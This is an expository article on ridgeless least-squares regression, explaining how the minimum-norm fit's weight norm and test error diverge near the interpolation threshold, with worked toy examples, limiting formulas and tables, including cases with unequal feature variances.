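# Weight-norm blow-up and phase transitions in ridgeless linear models

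## Ridgeless fits, load and the interpolation threshold

A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Training chooses the weights so that the predictions match known examples. When the model has more weights than examples, infinitely many choices usually match every example exactly, and the standard training method, started from zero, finds the one with the smallest weights. Statisticians call this fit "ridgeless" because it is the result of ridge regression, an older method that penalizes large weights, as the penalty shrinks to zero.

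The minimum size of the weights needed to fit the training examples depends on how many examples there are. Researchers want to know whether the size of the weights and the training error change suddenly when the number of examples per weight crosses a critical value, and what such a change means for predictions on new data.

Much of the interest in ridgeless fits comes from neural networks. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which networks could fit their training data exactly even after the labels were replaced with random ones. It also describes "lazy training", in which a network has so many weights that training barely changes them. Such a network is approximately linear in its weights, though not in its inputs. Outside that regime, a network also learns its own features, which a linear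 model with fixed features does not capture.

### Three weights and two data points

Suppose a model has three weights and two training examples. One example has inputs (1, 0, 1), the other has (0, 1, 1), and both have target 3. The weights must then satisfy w₁ + w₃ = 3 and w₂ + w₃ = 3. The solutions are (3 − t, 3 − t, t) for any number t, including (3, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). These fits differ in length. The sum of squared weights is 18 for (3, 3, 0) and 9 for (0, 0, 3), and it reaches its minimum, 6, at (1, 1, 2).

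That last triple is the minimum-norm interpolator, the weight vector with the smallest norm among all those that fit the training data exactly. "Norm" means Euclidean length unless the text names another. The choice of norm changes which fit is smallest. If the norm is the sum of absolute values, the smallest exact fit is (0, 0, 3).

Adding a third example with inputs (1, 1, 2.1) and target 7 leaves only one exact fit, the weights (−7, −7, 10), with a squared length of 198. The weights are this large because the new inputs are almost the sum of the inputs of the other two examples, but those two targets add up to only 6. The extra 0.1 in the last input, times its weight, has to supply the missing 1. A fourth example would, barring a coincidence, leave no exact fit. Adding a fourth weight instead could not make the smallest exact fit larger, because setting the new weight to zero gives back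 the old solution.

### The model and its errors

In the general set-up of Hastie and colleagues there are n training examples. Example i consists of a list xᵢ of p numbers, its features, and a response yᵢ. The responses follow

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ,

where β holds the true weights and εᵢ is noise, a random error with mean zero and variance σ² that does not depend on the features. Stacking the feature lists as rows gives an n × p matrix X, and stacking the responses gives a vector y. The training loss of a weight vector w, here the square loss, is ‖y − Xw‖²/n. The test error is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the noise-free value x₀ᵀβ at a fresh point x₀.

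Test error has two parts, bias and variance. If the features stay fixed and the noise is redrawn many times, bias measures how far the average fit lies from the true weights, and variance measures how widely individual fits scatter around that average. In the toy case, suppose the true weights are (3, 3, 0) and there is no noise. With two examples, the minimum-norm fit is still (1, 1, 2). The error is bias, and it arises because neither example contains any information about the direction (−1, −1, 1). With three examples and no noise, the third target would be 6 and the fit would recover (3, 3, 0). An error of 1 in that target changes the weights to (−7, −7, 10), and variance measures this kind of sensitivity.

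Ridge regression damps it by minimising ‖y − Xw‖²/n + λ‖w‖², where λ > 0 is the ridge penalty. The solution is unique:

ŵ_λ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

As λ goes to zero at fixed n and p, ŵ_λ approaches the ridgeless limit ŵ = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. If the rows of X are linearly independent, X⁺ equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ and ŵ is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that fits every training point exactly. If no exact fit exists, X⁺y is the least-squares fit, or the shortest one if there are several. In the two-example toy case, the ridge solution is (1, 1, 2) times 3/(3 + 2λ), so it is half its full size at λ = 1.5 and approaches full size as λ goes to zero.

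### Why gradient descent ends at the smallest fit

Gradient descent reaches the same place with no penalty in the objective. The algorithm starts from some weights and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the square loss each step has the form

w ← w + η Xᵀ(y − Xw),

with η the step size. The bracket holds the current errors, one per example. Multiplying by Xᵀ adds up the feature vectors xᵢ, each scaled by its own error, so every step is a combination of the data vectors. Weights that start at zero therefore never leave the span of the data, meaning the set of vectors one can build by scaling and adding the xᵢ.

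Hastie and colleagues take η no larger than one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, which guarantees convergence to a minimiser of the loss. When exact fits exist, the end point ŵ is an exact fit in the span of the xᵢ. Any other exact fit is ŵ + v for some nonzero v with Xv = 0. This v is perpendicular to every xᵢ and therefore to ŵ, so ‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖² by Pythagoras, and ŵ is the shortest exact fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the argument for gradient flow, the version with infinitely small steps. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives it for stochastic gradient descent, where each step uses one example and moves the weights along that example's feature vector. In the toy case, the errors at zero are both 3, so the first step is along (3, 3, 6), directly towards (1, 1, 2).

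This is what "implicit regularisation" means for linear models. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, use the term for a bias towards certain solutions that comes from the algorithm and is not enforced by the user. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) describes algorithms as behaving as though they used an explicit regulariser. The bias depends on the starting point and the parametrisation. Gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point, and in the two-example case it does not move at all from (3, 3, 0). Bartlett and colleagues also consider writing each weight as a square and running gradient flow from a tiny starting point. If the limit exists and fits the data, it has the smallest sum of absolute values, which in the toy case means (0, 0, 3). They distinguish these effects from what they call self-induced regularisation,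 which comes from unequal feature variances in the data and not from the training algorithm.

Models that fit the same training data exactly can perform quite differently on new data, and this difference cannot be seen in the training data. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compared five learning methods, none of them a linear model of the kind discussed here, on a task with 4,096 examples and about 15% wrong labels. All five matched the training labels almost perfectly, but their error rates on new data exceeded the best achievable rate by amounts ranging from 0.001, for a method built for the purpose, to 0.131, for a full-depth decision tree.

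### Load, threshold and double descent

The load, α, is the number of training samples divided by the number of adjustable weights, so it is n/p for a weight vector and n/d² for a d × d matrix. Hastie and colleagues use the inverse ratio, γ = p/n, and plots of error against model size also run from high load to low. In that literature, "beyond" the threshold therefore means at a load below it.

The interpolation threshold is the load at which it stops being possible to fit the training data exactly. For the square loss with noisy responses, it is α = 1, where the number of equations equals the number of unknowns. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the threshold by the shape of the solution set. Small models have no exact fit. At the threshold a marginal set of solutions appears, and in larger models it typically widens into a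 high-dimensional connected region. In the toy case, a line of fits shrinks to a point and then disappears as the load increases. Counting equations does not give the threshold for classification, because each example only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary.

The threshold is best known for the peak in test error near it. As a model grows with the data held fixed, test error first falls, then rises to this peak, then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent, but Huang and Deng trace its essential structure to earlier work in statistical physics on perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers. The pattern contradicts the older advice to keep a model well short of fitting its data exactly. Huang and Deng add that the exact theory covers linear regression, random features and kernel methods, while a complete account for deep nonlinear networks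 is still missing. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) also describes the cause as "still not well understood in full generality". Double descent describes only test error, and the weight norm may or may not follow the same curve.

### Sharp transitions and the order of limits

Learning theory borrows a strict notion of a phase transition from physics. *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) explains why a finite system cannot have one. Its free energy, the function from which one can calculate its other equilibrium properties, is always smooth because it is the logarithm of a finite sum of smooth positive terms. A jump, a kink or an infinite value can appear only when the number of terms is infinite. Kadanoff's example is a magnet's response to a weak field, plotted against temperature for increasing numbers of particles. Each finite system has a smooth, rounded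 peak, which is higher in larger systems, and only the infinite system has an infinite peak. Everyday samples contain so many particles that the rounding is too small to notice.

The counterpart for learning is the proportional limit, in which samples and weights both go to infinity while the load stays fixed. The ridgeless least-squares fit to any finite data set has a finite norm, such as the value 198 above, so a claim that the norm "diverges" at some load is about this limit. The rounding is still visible at the sizes people simulate. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a d × d matrix that stores pairs of vectors, a key and its target, and scores every candidate target when given a key. The paper compares its infinite-size theory with simulations at d = 600, or 360,000 weights. The margins, which measure how far the correct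 target's score lies above its strongest competitors, followed the predicted distribution with slightly rounded edges.

A ridgeless theory therefore involves two limits, size to infinity and penalty to zero, and their order can change the answer. Along each direction in which the training data vary, ridge regression removes a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the minimum-norm fit, where s is the mean squared value of the training data along that direction. Suppose a direction has s = 1/N in a system of size N. If λ goes to zero first, at fixed N, the fraction removed goes to 0, but if N goes to infinity first, at fixed λ, the fraction goes to 1 and stays there when λ then goes to zero. Directions in which the data vary weakly are the ones to worry about near the threshold, and the third example in the toy case added one.

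Many of the exact results take the problem size to infinity before taking the penalty λ to zero. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) prove their formula for a fixed positive λ and warn that its limit as λ goes to zero may not equal the test error of the true minimum-norm fit. They conjecture that the two are equal, but leave the proof to later work. Their simulations of the ridgeless case used λ = 10⁻⁸ for numerical stability. For a related estimator, which penalizes the sum of absolute weights, *Minimum $\ell_{1}$-norm interpolators* (2021) proves that both orders of limits give the same test error when exact fits exist.

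In the memory model, the meaning of "zero training loss" depends on the order of the limits. Barnfield and colleagues take the size to infinity first, so zero loss means only that the average loss over the stored pairs tends to zero, and a vanishing fraction of the pairs may still fail. At a fixed size, if even one pair cannot be fitted along with the others by any matrix, the training loss stays above zero however small the penalty.

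### Two ways for a norm to become infinite

The square loss penalizes overshooting a response as much as undershooting it by the same amount, so making the weights larger than an exact fit requires does not reduce the loss. The norm is therefore finite at loads on both sides of the threshold and can become infinite only at the threshold itself. This resembles Kadanoff's magnet, whose response is infinite at only one temperature.

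By contrast, the logistic loss, a common choice for classification, keeps falling as the margin of the correct answer grows and never reaches zero. At any load where some weights get every training example right, doubling those weights lowers the loss further, and the loss approaches zero only as the norm goes to infinity. At higher loads no weights get every example right, so doubling them makes the wrong scores larger as well as the right ones, and the norm settles at a finite value. Barnfield and colleagues call these two ranges of load the satisfiable phase and the unsatisfiable phase. They track the norm scale ν, the typical size of the scores, which for their matrix is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by d. In the ridgeless limit, 1/ν is zero throughout the satisfiable phase and positive throughout the unsatisfiable phase.

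Training loss does not distinguish these two patterns, since in both it goes to zero below the critical load and stays positive above it. Under the square loss, a large measured norm can be a sign that the load is close to the threshold, but under a logistic loss with almost no penalty, a model far below capacity also has a large norm.

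## Square loss with equal feature variances: the norm diverges when samples equal parameters

For the square loss with p independent features, each with mean zero and variance one, a short calculation gives the exact weight norm, test error and training loss at every load except the threshold, where the number of samples equals the number of weights. If the responses contain any noise, the norm and the test error grow without limit as the load approaches the threshold, whereas the training loss only changes slope there.

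### How small singular values produce large weights

The singular value decomposition breaks the action of a data matrix X into separate directions. Each direction vₖ in the space of weights pairs with a direction uₖ in the space of responses, and the singular value aₖ measures how strongly the training data vary along vₖ. Multiplying a weight vector by X stretches its component along vₖ by the factor aₖ. The ridgeless fit ŵ = X⁺y undoes the stretching, dividing the component of y along uₖ by aₖ wherever aₖ is not zero. With y = Xβ + ε, this gives

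ŵ = Πβ + Σₖ (uₖ·ε / aₖ) vₖ,

where Π projects onto the span of the data. The first term is never longer than β, because a projection cannot lengthen a vector. The second term, the noise part, has no such limit. Its average squared length over redraws of the noise is σ² Σₖ 1/aₖ², so a single tiny singular value can outweigh all the others together.

In the toy case with three examples, the singular values are about 3.07, 1 and 0.0326. An error of 1 in the third target has a component of about 0.565 along the weakest direction. Dividing this component by 0.0326 gives a shift in the weights of about 17.3, almost the whole distance between the true weights (3, 3, 0) and the fitted weights (−7, −7, 10).

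*Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold* (Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why small singular values tend to appear near p = n. The first example varies in only one direction. The second usually points partly along the first, so only the remainder contributes to a second direction. When there are almost p examples, few directions are unused, so a new example's remainder is usually short. Beyond p examples, no new directions are left, and each further example adds variation along the existing ones, so the smallest singular value rises again. The third toy example lies only 0.058 from the plane through the first two, and 1/0.058 is again 17.3.

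Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, work with the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which are the squared singular values aₖ². For random X in the proportional limit, with γ = p/n, the nonzero eigenvalues divided by n fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². The lower edge is about 0.086 at γ = 0.5 and 0.0026 at γ = 0.9. It reaches zero at γ = 1 and is positive again for γ > 1.

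### The limiting norm, test error and training loss

Hastie and colleagues write r² for the squared length of the true weights and let n and p go to infinity at a fixed γ. The features need not be Gaussian, but their entries must be independent with slightly more than four finite moments. The expected squared norm of the ridgeless fit, given the features, then tends to

r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

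r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

The proof is easiest to follow for Gaussian features, for which *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives exact results at finite n and p. The first case is p > n. The n examples span a random n-dimensional subspace, and projecting β onto it keeps a fraction n/p of its squared length on average, which gives the term r²/γ. The noise part requires Σₖ 1/aₖ², the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Entry i is one over the squared distance from example i to the span of the other examples. That squared distance is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, so its reciprocal has mean 1/(p − n − 1). The n entries therefore sum to n/(p − n − 1) on average, which tends to 1/(γ − 1).

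For p < n the data span the whole weight space, so the fit keeps all of β. Applying the same distance argument to the columns of X instead of its rows gives p/(n − p − 1) for the noise part, which tends to γ/(1 − γ).

The test error has a similar formula. Hastie and colleagues prove that it tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ) below γ = 1 and to r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) above. The training loss follows from counting dimensions. When p < n, the fit can absorb the noise in p of the n directions of the response space and leaves the noise in the other n − p. The loss therefore tends to σ²(1 − γ), and it is zero for γ above 1. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formulas give these values:

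| γ = p/n | Load α = n/p | Squared norm | Test error | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 14 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 104 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 0 |

Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 the training loss falls by only 0.09, while the squared norm rises from 14 to 104, so the value of the loss just below γ = 1 doesn't indicate how large the weights are. The loss reaches zero continuously at γ = 1 and then stays there, which gives it a kink but no jump at the threshold.

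The noise contributes the same amount to the squared norm and to the test error because the features have equal variances. An error of a given size then adds the same amount to the test error whichever weight it is in. Above γ = 1, the signal contributes only r²/γ to the squared norm, out of a true squared length of r², and the missing r²(1 − 1/γ) appears in the test error as bias. As γ grows, the norm therefore goes to zero, while the test error approaches r², the error of a model that always predicts zero.

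The test error also has a second minimum that the norm lacks, since the squared norm falls steadily as γ increases above 1. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the ridgeless fit beats the model that always predicts zero when γ is below 0.83 or above 1.25. Its lowest test error in the upper range is about 3.47, at γ ≈ 1.81. If the noise variance is at least as large as r², no ridgeless fit with γ above 1 does better than predicting zero.

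### Without noise the norm stays finite

Setting σ² to zero in the formulas removes the divergence. The squared norm is then r² for γ ≤ 1 and r²/γ for γ > 1, so for r² = 5 it stays at 5 until γ = 1 and then declines, reaching 4.55 at γ = 1.1. The small singular values are still present, but they don't inflate the norm, because the component of the noise-free responses Xβ along uₖ is already proportional to aₖ. Dividing by aₖ recovers the corresponding component of β.

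*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the early physics work on the peak in test error to a 1989 paper by Vallet and colleagues, who saw the peak in experiments with classifiers trained by minimum-norm regression on artificial data. A year later, Opper and colleagues derived a peak at α = 1 for an infinitely large model. Duin published similar curves for real data in 2000. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) gives the older name for the effect, "peaking", and notes that regularisation avoids it.

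In the same early literature, Krogh and Hertz treated the noise-free case in detail. Their linear model learns from examples labelled by a "teacher", a second linear model with fixed weights. If the model starts from zero weights, its final test error, as a fraction of r², is 1 − α when the load α is below 1 and zero when it is above 1. The transition at α = 1 is therefore from imperfect to perfect generalisation, and the error stays finite on both sides.

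In the noise-free model, the training time diverges at α = 1. Gradient descent corrects the error along vₖ at a rate proportional to aₖ², so the weakest direction is the slowest to learn. Krogh and Hertz found a training time proportional to 1/(1 − √α)² on both sides of the transition. At α = 1 the error still goes to zero, but only as one over the square root of the training time. When they added random disturbances to the weight updates, the error diverged as 1/(√α − 1) as the load fell towards 1. These disturbances differ from label noise, but they contribute to the error through the same sum of reciprocal eigenvalues.

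### Missing features act as noise

Real responses usually depend on quantities that the model does not include. Hastie and colleagues study this by splitting the true signal between features that the model sees and independent features that it does not. If the visible features account for a fraction κ of r², then the formulas for the norm still hold after two substitutions:

r² becomes κr², and σ² becomes σ² + (1 − κ)r².

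The hidden part of the signal affects the fit exactly as noise does. With r² = 5, κ = 0.8 and noiseless measurements, the effective noise variance is 1, and the norm diverges exactly as in the table. The same substitutions apply to the test error, which also gains a term (1 − κ)r² for the part of the response that no choice of visible weights can predict.

An example by Belkin and colleagues has 100 relevant features, 40 samples, true weights with squared norm 1, and noise variance 0.04. The model uses p features chosen at random. At p = 42, their formula gives a squared prediction error of about 25, measured against noisy test responses. The effective noise variance is 0.62, of which 0.58 comes from the 58 omitted features. At p = 100, the model includes every relevant feature and the error is about 0.67, lower than at any p up to 40. The expected squared norm of the fitted weights falls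 from about 25 at p = 42 to 0.43 at p = 100.

In this example, adding features beyond the threshold helps because it moves the model away from p = n and gives it access to signal in features it had omitted. The result depends on choosing features without regard to their usefulness. When Belkin and colleagues instead added the most useful features first, the lowest error occurred at some p no larger than n.

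Schaeffer and colleagues generalize this point by writing each response as the best linear prediction plus a residual from any source. Random noise, missing features and a nonlinear relationship all leave residuals that the small singular values can amplify, and the last two can do so even when the labels contain no randomness. This is why random-feature models, whose features are fixed nonlinear functions of the inputs, can diverge without label noise.

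### What rounds the peak

#### Finite size

In a finite system the peak has a width of a few parameters. For Gaussian features, Belkin and colleagues find that the expected test error is infinite only at p = n − 1, n and n + 1. At n = 200 and σ² = 1 their formulas give the following averages for the noise part of the squared norm, beside the values from the infinite-size theory:

| p | Exact average at n = 200 | Infinite-size value |
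|---|---|---|
| 180 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 198 | 198 | 99 |
| 199 to 201 | infinite | 199 and 200 at the two ends, infinite at p = 200 |
| 202 | 200 | 100 |
| 220 | 10.5 | 10 |

The infinite-size theory is thus accurate to about 5% when the threshold is twenty parameters away, but off by a factor of two when it is two parameters away.

These averages are infinite even though each fit is finite. At p = n, the squared distance from one example to the span of the others is the square of a normal variable, which comes close to zero often enough to make the average of its reciprocal square infinite. For a typical data set, the squared norm at p = n is of order nσ², because the smallest singular value of a square Gaussian matrix is usually of order 1/√n. As n grows, the height of this typical peak increases in proportion to n, and its width on the γ axis shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

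A lower bound of the same order holds for many non-Gaussian feature distributions. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves that label noise alone contributes at least σ²n/(p + 1 − n) to the expected test error when p ≥ n, which is 200σ² at p = n = 200. The proof requires only that the features have finite second moments with an invertible moment matrix, that the noise variance is at least σ² everywhere, and that the data matrix has full rank with probability one. Holzmüller verifies these conditions for polynomial features, random Fourier features and the outputs of random deep networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. The bound also applies to the noise part of the squared norm when the features have equal variances, but with unequal variances the norm and the test error must be analyzed separately.

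The location of a norm peak depends on the problem. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) constructs least-squares problems in which the expected squared norm has a local maximum when there are fewer features than samples.

#### A small ridge penalty

A ridge penalty λ replaces the factor 1/aₖ on each noise component by aₖ/(aₖ² + nλ). This factor goes to zero as aₖ does, so the weakest directions no longer dominate. In terms of the eigenvalues s = aₖ²/n, the noise part of the squared norm becomes an average of σ²γs/(s + λ)² over the limiting eigenvalue distribution. At γ = 1 the density of that distribution near zero is 1/(π√s), and integrating gives

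noise part ≈ σ²/(2√λ) for small λ.

The same result follows from the ridge formula of Hastie and colleagues, whose variance term equals the noise part of the squared norm when the feature variances are equal. The signal adds at most r². With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the full formula at γ = 1 gives a squared norm of about 8.8 for λ = 0.01 and about 54 for λ = 0.0001. The cap grows as 1/√λ, so making the penalty a hundred times smaller raises it only tenfold.

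The penalty also determines the width of the rounded region. It changes the fit substantially where λ exceeds the lower edge of the eigenvalues, which is close to (1 − γ)²/4 near the threshold. This happens within about 2√λ of γ = 1, so λ = 0.01 flattens the peak between roughly γ = 0.8 and γ = 1.2, while λ = 0.0001 affects only the range from 0.98 to 1.02. A numerical experiment that adds a small penalty for stability can fail to show any divergence if the penalty is too large for the grid of model sizes.

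The cap can be used to prove the divergence at γ = 1, where the formula for γ ≠ 1 is undefined. On any data set, the ridgeless fit's norm is at least as large as the ridge fit's. At γ = 1, its noise part must therefore exceed roughly σ²/(2√λ) for every small λ, so it is infinite. *Triple descent in quantum linear regression* (2026) uses this argument for features obtained by measuring a quantum system. In that setting, the variance of the minimum-norm fit diverges as the ratio of measured outputs to training examples tends to one. Its median also diverges, so the divergence is not due only to a few unlucky data sets.

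A well-chosen penalty removes the divergence at the threshold. Hastie and colleagues find that the penalty σ²γ/r² minimises the limiting test error. At γ = 1 in the running example, this gives λ = 0.2, which lowers the test error from infinity to about 1.8 and the squared norm to about 3.2. Krogh and Hertz had obtained the equivalent rule decades earlier in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, where the best penalty equals the noise variance divided by the mean squared teacher weight in their units. Choosing λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the model on examples left out of the fit, gives the same limiting error without knowledge of σ² or r². When features are missing, Hastie and colleagues find that the optimally tuned model has its lowest error close to γ = 1, where the ridgeless fit is worst.

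Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, since the weakest directions take the longest to learn. At γ = 1 the noise part of the squared norm grows only as the square root of the training time, so a run of any fixed length ends with a finite norm. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and related practices may be why the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Those models are nonlinear, so the suggestion is more a plausible extrapolation from the linear theory than a test of it.

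### Checks on simulated and real data

Hastie and colleagues compared their limiting curves with simulations at n = 200, using independent standard normal features and p = γn for a range of γ. The simulated test errors follow the curves, both when the model includes all relevant features and when some are missing. Another simulation passed 100 Gaussian inputs through a random one-layer network and used the outputs as features. The chosen activation function removes correlations between features, and the theory predicts the same limiting error as for independent features. The plots show test error rather than the norm, but both contain the same diverging term, so the simulations also support the predicted growth of the norm.

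Schaeffer and colleagues fitted ordinary linear regression to real data on California house prices, diabetes and life expectancy, and to one synthetic data set. They held the number of features fixed and varied the number of training examples. Test error spiked at the interpolation threshold on all four data sets. The singular-value argument applies to real features, but the exact formulas above do not, because real features are correlated and have unequal variances.

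To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues listed the quantities that multiply together in the noise part of a prediction:

(1/aₖ) × (x₀·vₖ) × (uₖ·e),

where x₀ is the test point and e holds the residuals of the best linear model. They then removed one factor at a time. Setting all singular values below a cutoff to zero took away the large values of 1/aₖ. Projecting the test points onto the strongest training directions took away large values of x₀·vₖ. For the last factor, they fitted a linear model to the whole data set and replaced every target with that model's prediction, which made all residuals zero. Each change partly or wholly prevented the spike.

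These experiments separate the weight norm from the test error, which the equal-variance formulas cannot do. The norm depends on the singular values and the residuals but not on the test points, so projecting the test points reduces the spike in test error without changing the weights. A large norm harms predictions only if new inputs vary along the directions in which the weights are large.

*Double Descent Demystified*, a longer and more pedagogical version of the same work, reports an experiment that deliberately exploits the mechanism by altering the training residuals along the directions uₖ with the smallest singular values. The fitted models had the same training error as before, but their test error was ten to a thousand times larger.

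## Unequal feature variances: when the blow-up becomes a step or a smooth rise

With equal feature variances, label noise adds the same amount to the squared norm and to the test error, so both diverge at the same load. Real features rarely have equal variances. For example, average brightness varies much more between photographs than the difference between two neighbouring pixels does. With unequal variances, the norm can increase by orders of magnitude at a load far below 1, keep rising while the test error falls, or grow smoothly with no threshold.

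### The implicit ridge

Let feature j have mean zero and variance sⱼ, which now denotes the true variance rather than the mean square in the training data. If the features are correlated, the same formulas apply after rotating the axes to uncorrelated directions, because the rotation changes neither the predictions nor the Euclidean norm.

The effective dimension at a penalty λ is the number of features that count at that penalty:

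Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ).

A feature whose variance is far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum. A feature whose variance is far below λ adds very little, although many such features can add up. The sum equals p at λ = 0 and falls steadily towards zero as λ grows. If p is larger than n, exactly one positive penalty makes it equal to the number of samples:

Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ*) = n.

This penalty, λ*, is the implicit ridge. If p is no larger than n, λ* is zero.

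The ridgeless fit behaves as if someone had applied this penalty. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, prove this by comparing it with a simpler problem, in which a noisy measurement of each true weight βⱼ is available separately. Ridge regression with penalty λ* then gives the weight

ŵⱼ = βⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ*) + (ω/√n) gⱼ √sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ*),

where gⱼ is a standard normal variable and ω² is σ² plus the test error of the fit itself. The test error enters because a mistake in one weight acts as noise in the estimation of the others. The two problems agree on the norm and on any other quantity that changes no faster than the weights do, with an error that vanishes as n and p grow in proportion. The proof requires that the variances stay bounded and that not too many of them are close to zero. For non-Gaussian features, the variances must all stay away from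 zero, and the result holds for most true weight vectors but not necessarily for all.

### The noise part of the squared norm is σ²/λ*

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, derive the limiting norm for any set of variances. Write

A = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ*)² and D = Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ + λ*)².

The noise part of the squared norm then tends to σ²A/(n − D), and the variance part of the test error tends to σ²D/(n − D). Each term of D has one more factor sⱼ than the matching term of A, because an error in weight j affects predictions in proportion to the variance of feature j. For the norm, the definition of λ* leads to a much shorter formula:

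n = Σⱼ sⱼ(sⱼ + λ*)/(sⱼ + λ*)² = D + λ*A,

n − D = λ*A,

noise part = σ²A/(λ*A) = σ²/λ*.

The distance argument from the equal-variance case gives the same answer, because the squared distance from one training example to the span of the others is now about nλ*. When the implicit ridge λ* is small, each example lies almost entirely within the span of the others.

The signal part of the squared norm tends to Σⱼ βⱼ² sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ*), which is at most r². So if the true weights have fixed length, the norm can diverge only if the labels contain noise and λ* goes to zero. With equal variances of 1, the implicit-ridge equation becomes p/(1 + λ*) = n, so λ* = γ − 1, which reproduces the earlier formulas.

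For any finite set of features with positive variances, λ* reaches zero only at n = p, so unequal variances do not move the strict divergence. They change its size. Just below a load of 1, λ* is close to (p − n)/Σⱼ(1/sⱼ), and the noise part is therefore close to

σ² Σⱼ(1/sⱼ)/(p − n).

Above a load of 1, Wang and colleagues find the same expression with n − p in the denominator. The features with the smallest variances dominate the sum of 1/sⱼ and can make the norm very large. The test error in this range is σ²p/(n − p) whatever the variances are.

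With a fixed set of features, the equation for λ* implies that each added sample lowers λ*, which increases both the signal and noise parts of the norm. The limiting norm therefore rises all the way from n = 0 to n = p, whether slowly or steeply, without peaking earlier.

### A step in the norm and a peak in the test error

Take 100 strong features with variance 1 and 10,000 weak features with variance 0.00001. The weak features have a total variance of only 0.1, compared with 100 for the strong ones, and the interpolation threshold is at n = 10,100. The formulas of Wang and colleagues give the following values, all in units of σ² except λ*:

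| Samples n | Implicit ridge λ* | Noise in squared norm, strong features | Noise in squared norm, weak features | Test-error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| 200 | 0.00099 | 1.0 | 1,010 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00010 | 0.12 | 9,890 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.000010 | 0.04 | 96,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000001 | 1.0 | 9,900,000 | 100 |

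Well below n = 100, the strong features can fit the data by themselves, and the noise part is close to σ²n/(100 − n), the equal-variance formula for a model with 100 features. This formula diverges at n = 100, but the weak features keep the noise part finite. They contribute about 0.1 to the squared length of each training example, and because there are so many of them, the weak parts of different examples are almost perpendicular. They therefore affect the strong weights like an explicit penalty of λ = 0.1/n, which is 0.001 at n = 100. For this penalty, the earlier formula for a rounded peak, σ²/(2√λ), gives 15.8σ², close to the 15.3σ² in the table.

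Above n = 100, the strong features cannot match every noisy label, so the weak features must fit the rest. Correcting an error of size e in one label requires weak weights with a squared length of about e²/0.1, or 10e². Each further sample adds roughly 10σ² to the squared norm, and slightly more as the weak features start to be used up. The total noise part rises from about 8σ² at n = 90 to 109σ² at n = 110, and does not fall afterwards.

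The step becomes sharper as the weak features become weaker. If their variance goes to zero while their number stays the same, the limiting norm is finite below n = 100 and infinite at every n from 100 up to the threshold. This is a third pattern of blow-up, besides those of the equal-variance model, where the norm is infinite at a single point, and logistic loss, where it is infinite below capacity.

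The test error does peak at n = 100, then falls to a minimum of about 0.22σ² near n = 1,000. At this minimum, almost all of the squared norm is in the weak features, where each unit of squared norm adds only 0.00001 to the test error. The weak features have a squared norm of 9,890σ² and therefore add about 0.10σ², slightly less than the 0.12σ² from the strong features. As n increases further, the weak features contribute more, and both the norm and the test error diverge at n = 10,100.

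The norm stays large even far above the threshold. With 20,200 samples, two per weight, the test-error variance is σ², but the noise part of the squared norm is still about 99,000σ². A large norm under the square loss therefore indicates a nearby threshold only if the features have similar variances.

### Strong and weak features in the proportional limit

*Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco, 2021) studies strong and weak features whose numbers grow in proportion to n. In its plots, 35% of the features are strong. The variance of the ridgeless fit has an extra peak where the number of samples equals the number of strong features, if the strong features have sufficiently larger variance than the weak ones. Simulations with 256 features, averaged over 20 repetitions, agree with the limiting curves.

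The bias can also peak there when the true weights are larger on the weak features, because much of the signal then comes from directions the fit can barely estimate. The unexplained part of the response acts as noise, as missing features do.

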